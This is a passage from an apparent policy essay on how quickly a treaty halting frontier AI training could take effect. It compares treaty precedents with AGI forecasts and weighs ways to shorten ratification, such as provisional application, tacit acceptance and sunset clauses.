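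China's approval came on 6 November, less than four months after the signing, while the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

China could move quickly because the agreement commits its members to little and because China, as the host, had the most to gain. Its speed is weak evidence that it would ratify a halt just as fast, but it suggests that China's procedures wouldn't be the obstacle if its leaders wanted a halt.

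#### Talks between the United States and China

In July 2026 the two governments were still preparing for their first official AI talks of Trump's presidency, according to TNW. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) pointed out that this agreement did not appear in any written statement.

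Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had agreed in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The autumn talks may have been more substantive, but they produced less in writing. The United States and China, which have about 82% of the world's AI compute, have begun to discuss the problem but don't appear to be negotiating limits on frontier training.

### Treaty time and AI time

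Several prominent forecasters expect very capable AI within the time that an ordinary treaty takes:

- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to a Digg report of 25 November 2026.
- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026.
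- In *AI 2040*, published in 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and their colleagues describe superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments make a deal.

These forecasts are about different things and could easily be wrong. Two of the three forecasters work for a frontier developer. The table shows when a treaty would take effect if serious negotiations began in January 2027 and followed the timelines of various precedents.

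| Precedent | Time from first talks to entry into force | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, counting only the Moscow talks | 3 months | March 2027 |
| Nuclear accident convention, counting from the explosion | 6 months | July 2027 |
| Two years of drafting, then the median for the agreements KEI lists | 3.8 years | October 2030 |
| Partial test ban, counting from 1958 | 4.9 years | December 2031 |
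| Two years of drafting, then the median for environmental treaties | 6.4 years | June 2033 |
| High Seas Treaty, counting from its formal negotiations in 2018 | 7.4 years | May 2034 |

Only the first two would be fast enough if Legg's or Hassabis's forecast is right, and both depended on earlier work that isn't in the table. If superintelligence is fifteen years away, any of these would be fast enough, as long as compliance followed soon after.

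A slow treaty can also be outdated by the time it takes effect. Suppose governments adopt a fixed cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations on training runs, and algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year. After 4.4 years, a run at the cap could produce a model that would have taken about 125 times as many operations, or more than 10<sup>26</sup>, when governments wrote the cap. That is about the size of the largest known runs of 2025. Negotiators who expect a normal delay would have to set a much lower cap, or let it fall automatically while states are still ratifying.

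### Ways to shorten the delay

Governments have found several ways to speed up a treaty. Each one gives something up.

States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it formally enters into force. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main set of world trade rules, this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, but they promised to follow much of it only as far as their existing laws allowed. A state can usually end provisional application by announcing that it won't become a party, without the long notice period that full members may face. This is a serious drawback for a halt, because each side needs to know that the other can't leave overnight.

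Once a treaty is in force, members can amend it faster through tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as consent. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, two thirds of the parties had to accept each amendment explicitly, which took so long that several never took effect. Under the 1974 version, most amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Governments used this procedure for new port and ship security rules after the attacks of September 2001. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004.

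Tacit acceptance would suit the technical limits in an AI treaty, such as the maximum size of a training run, but it can't bring the original treaty into force. It also reduces the role of legislatures, and a government that never objected may not have prepared to comply.

An American president can avoid a Senate vote by making an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did to join the Paris Agreement. A later president can leave just as easily, as Donald Trump has done twice. A president would also need authority under American law to stop companies from training models. If existing laws weren't enough, Congress would have to pass a new one, which would use up much of the time saved.

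A coalition forms faster if it starts with few members. India and Sri Lanka concluded a trade agreement in 1998 after 26 days of talks. A small coalition can leave out governments that would delay it, but it may need those governments. States that had no part in writing the rules may also be reluctant to accept them later.

Negotiators may also reach agreement sooner if the agreement has an end date. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, compared a random sample of international agreements. Those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Governments are presumably less afraid of a bad bargain if it will expire, though part of the difference could arise because governments in a hurry choose temporary agreements. When a temporary agreement ends, members have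 to negotiate again or let the limits lapse. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 with no successor in force. An AI halt with an end date might expire just when developers were closest to building the most capable systems.

Drafting a text in advance requires the least sacrifice. Lawyers and technical experts have to do some work, and may prepare for the wrong disaster, but nobody has to give up any safeguards or members. The drafts by MIRI and by Conjecture and ControlAI are a start. But governments, or an agency they belonged to, wrote the papers that helped in 1963 and 1986, so officials already knew what they could accept. The closest equivalent for AI would be for American and Chinese officials to use their new dialogue to agree on definitions, ways of counting chips and inspection procedures, even while neither government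 is willing to stop.
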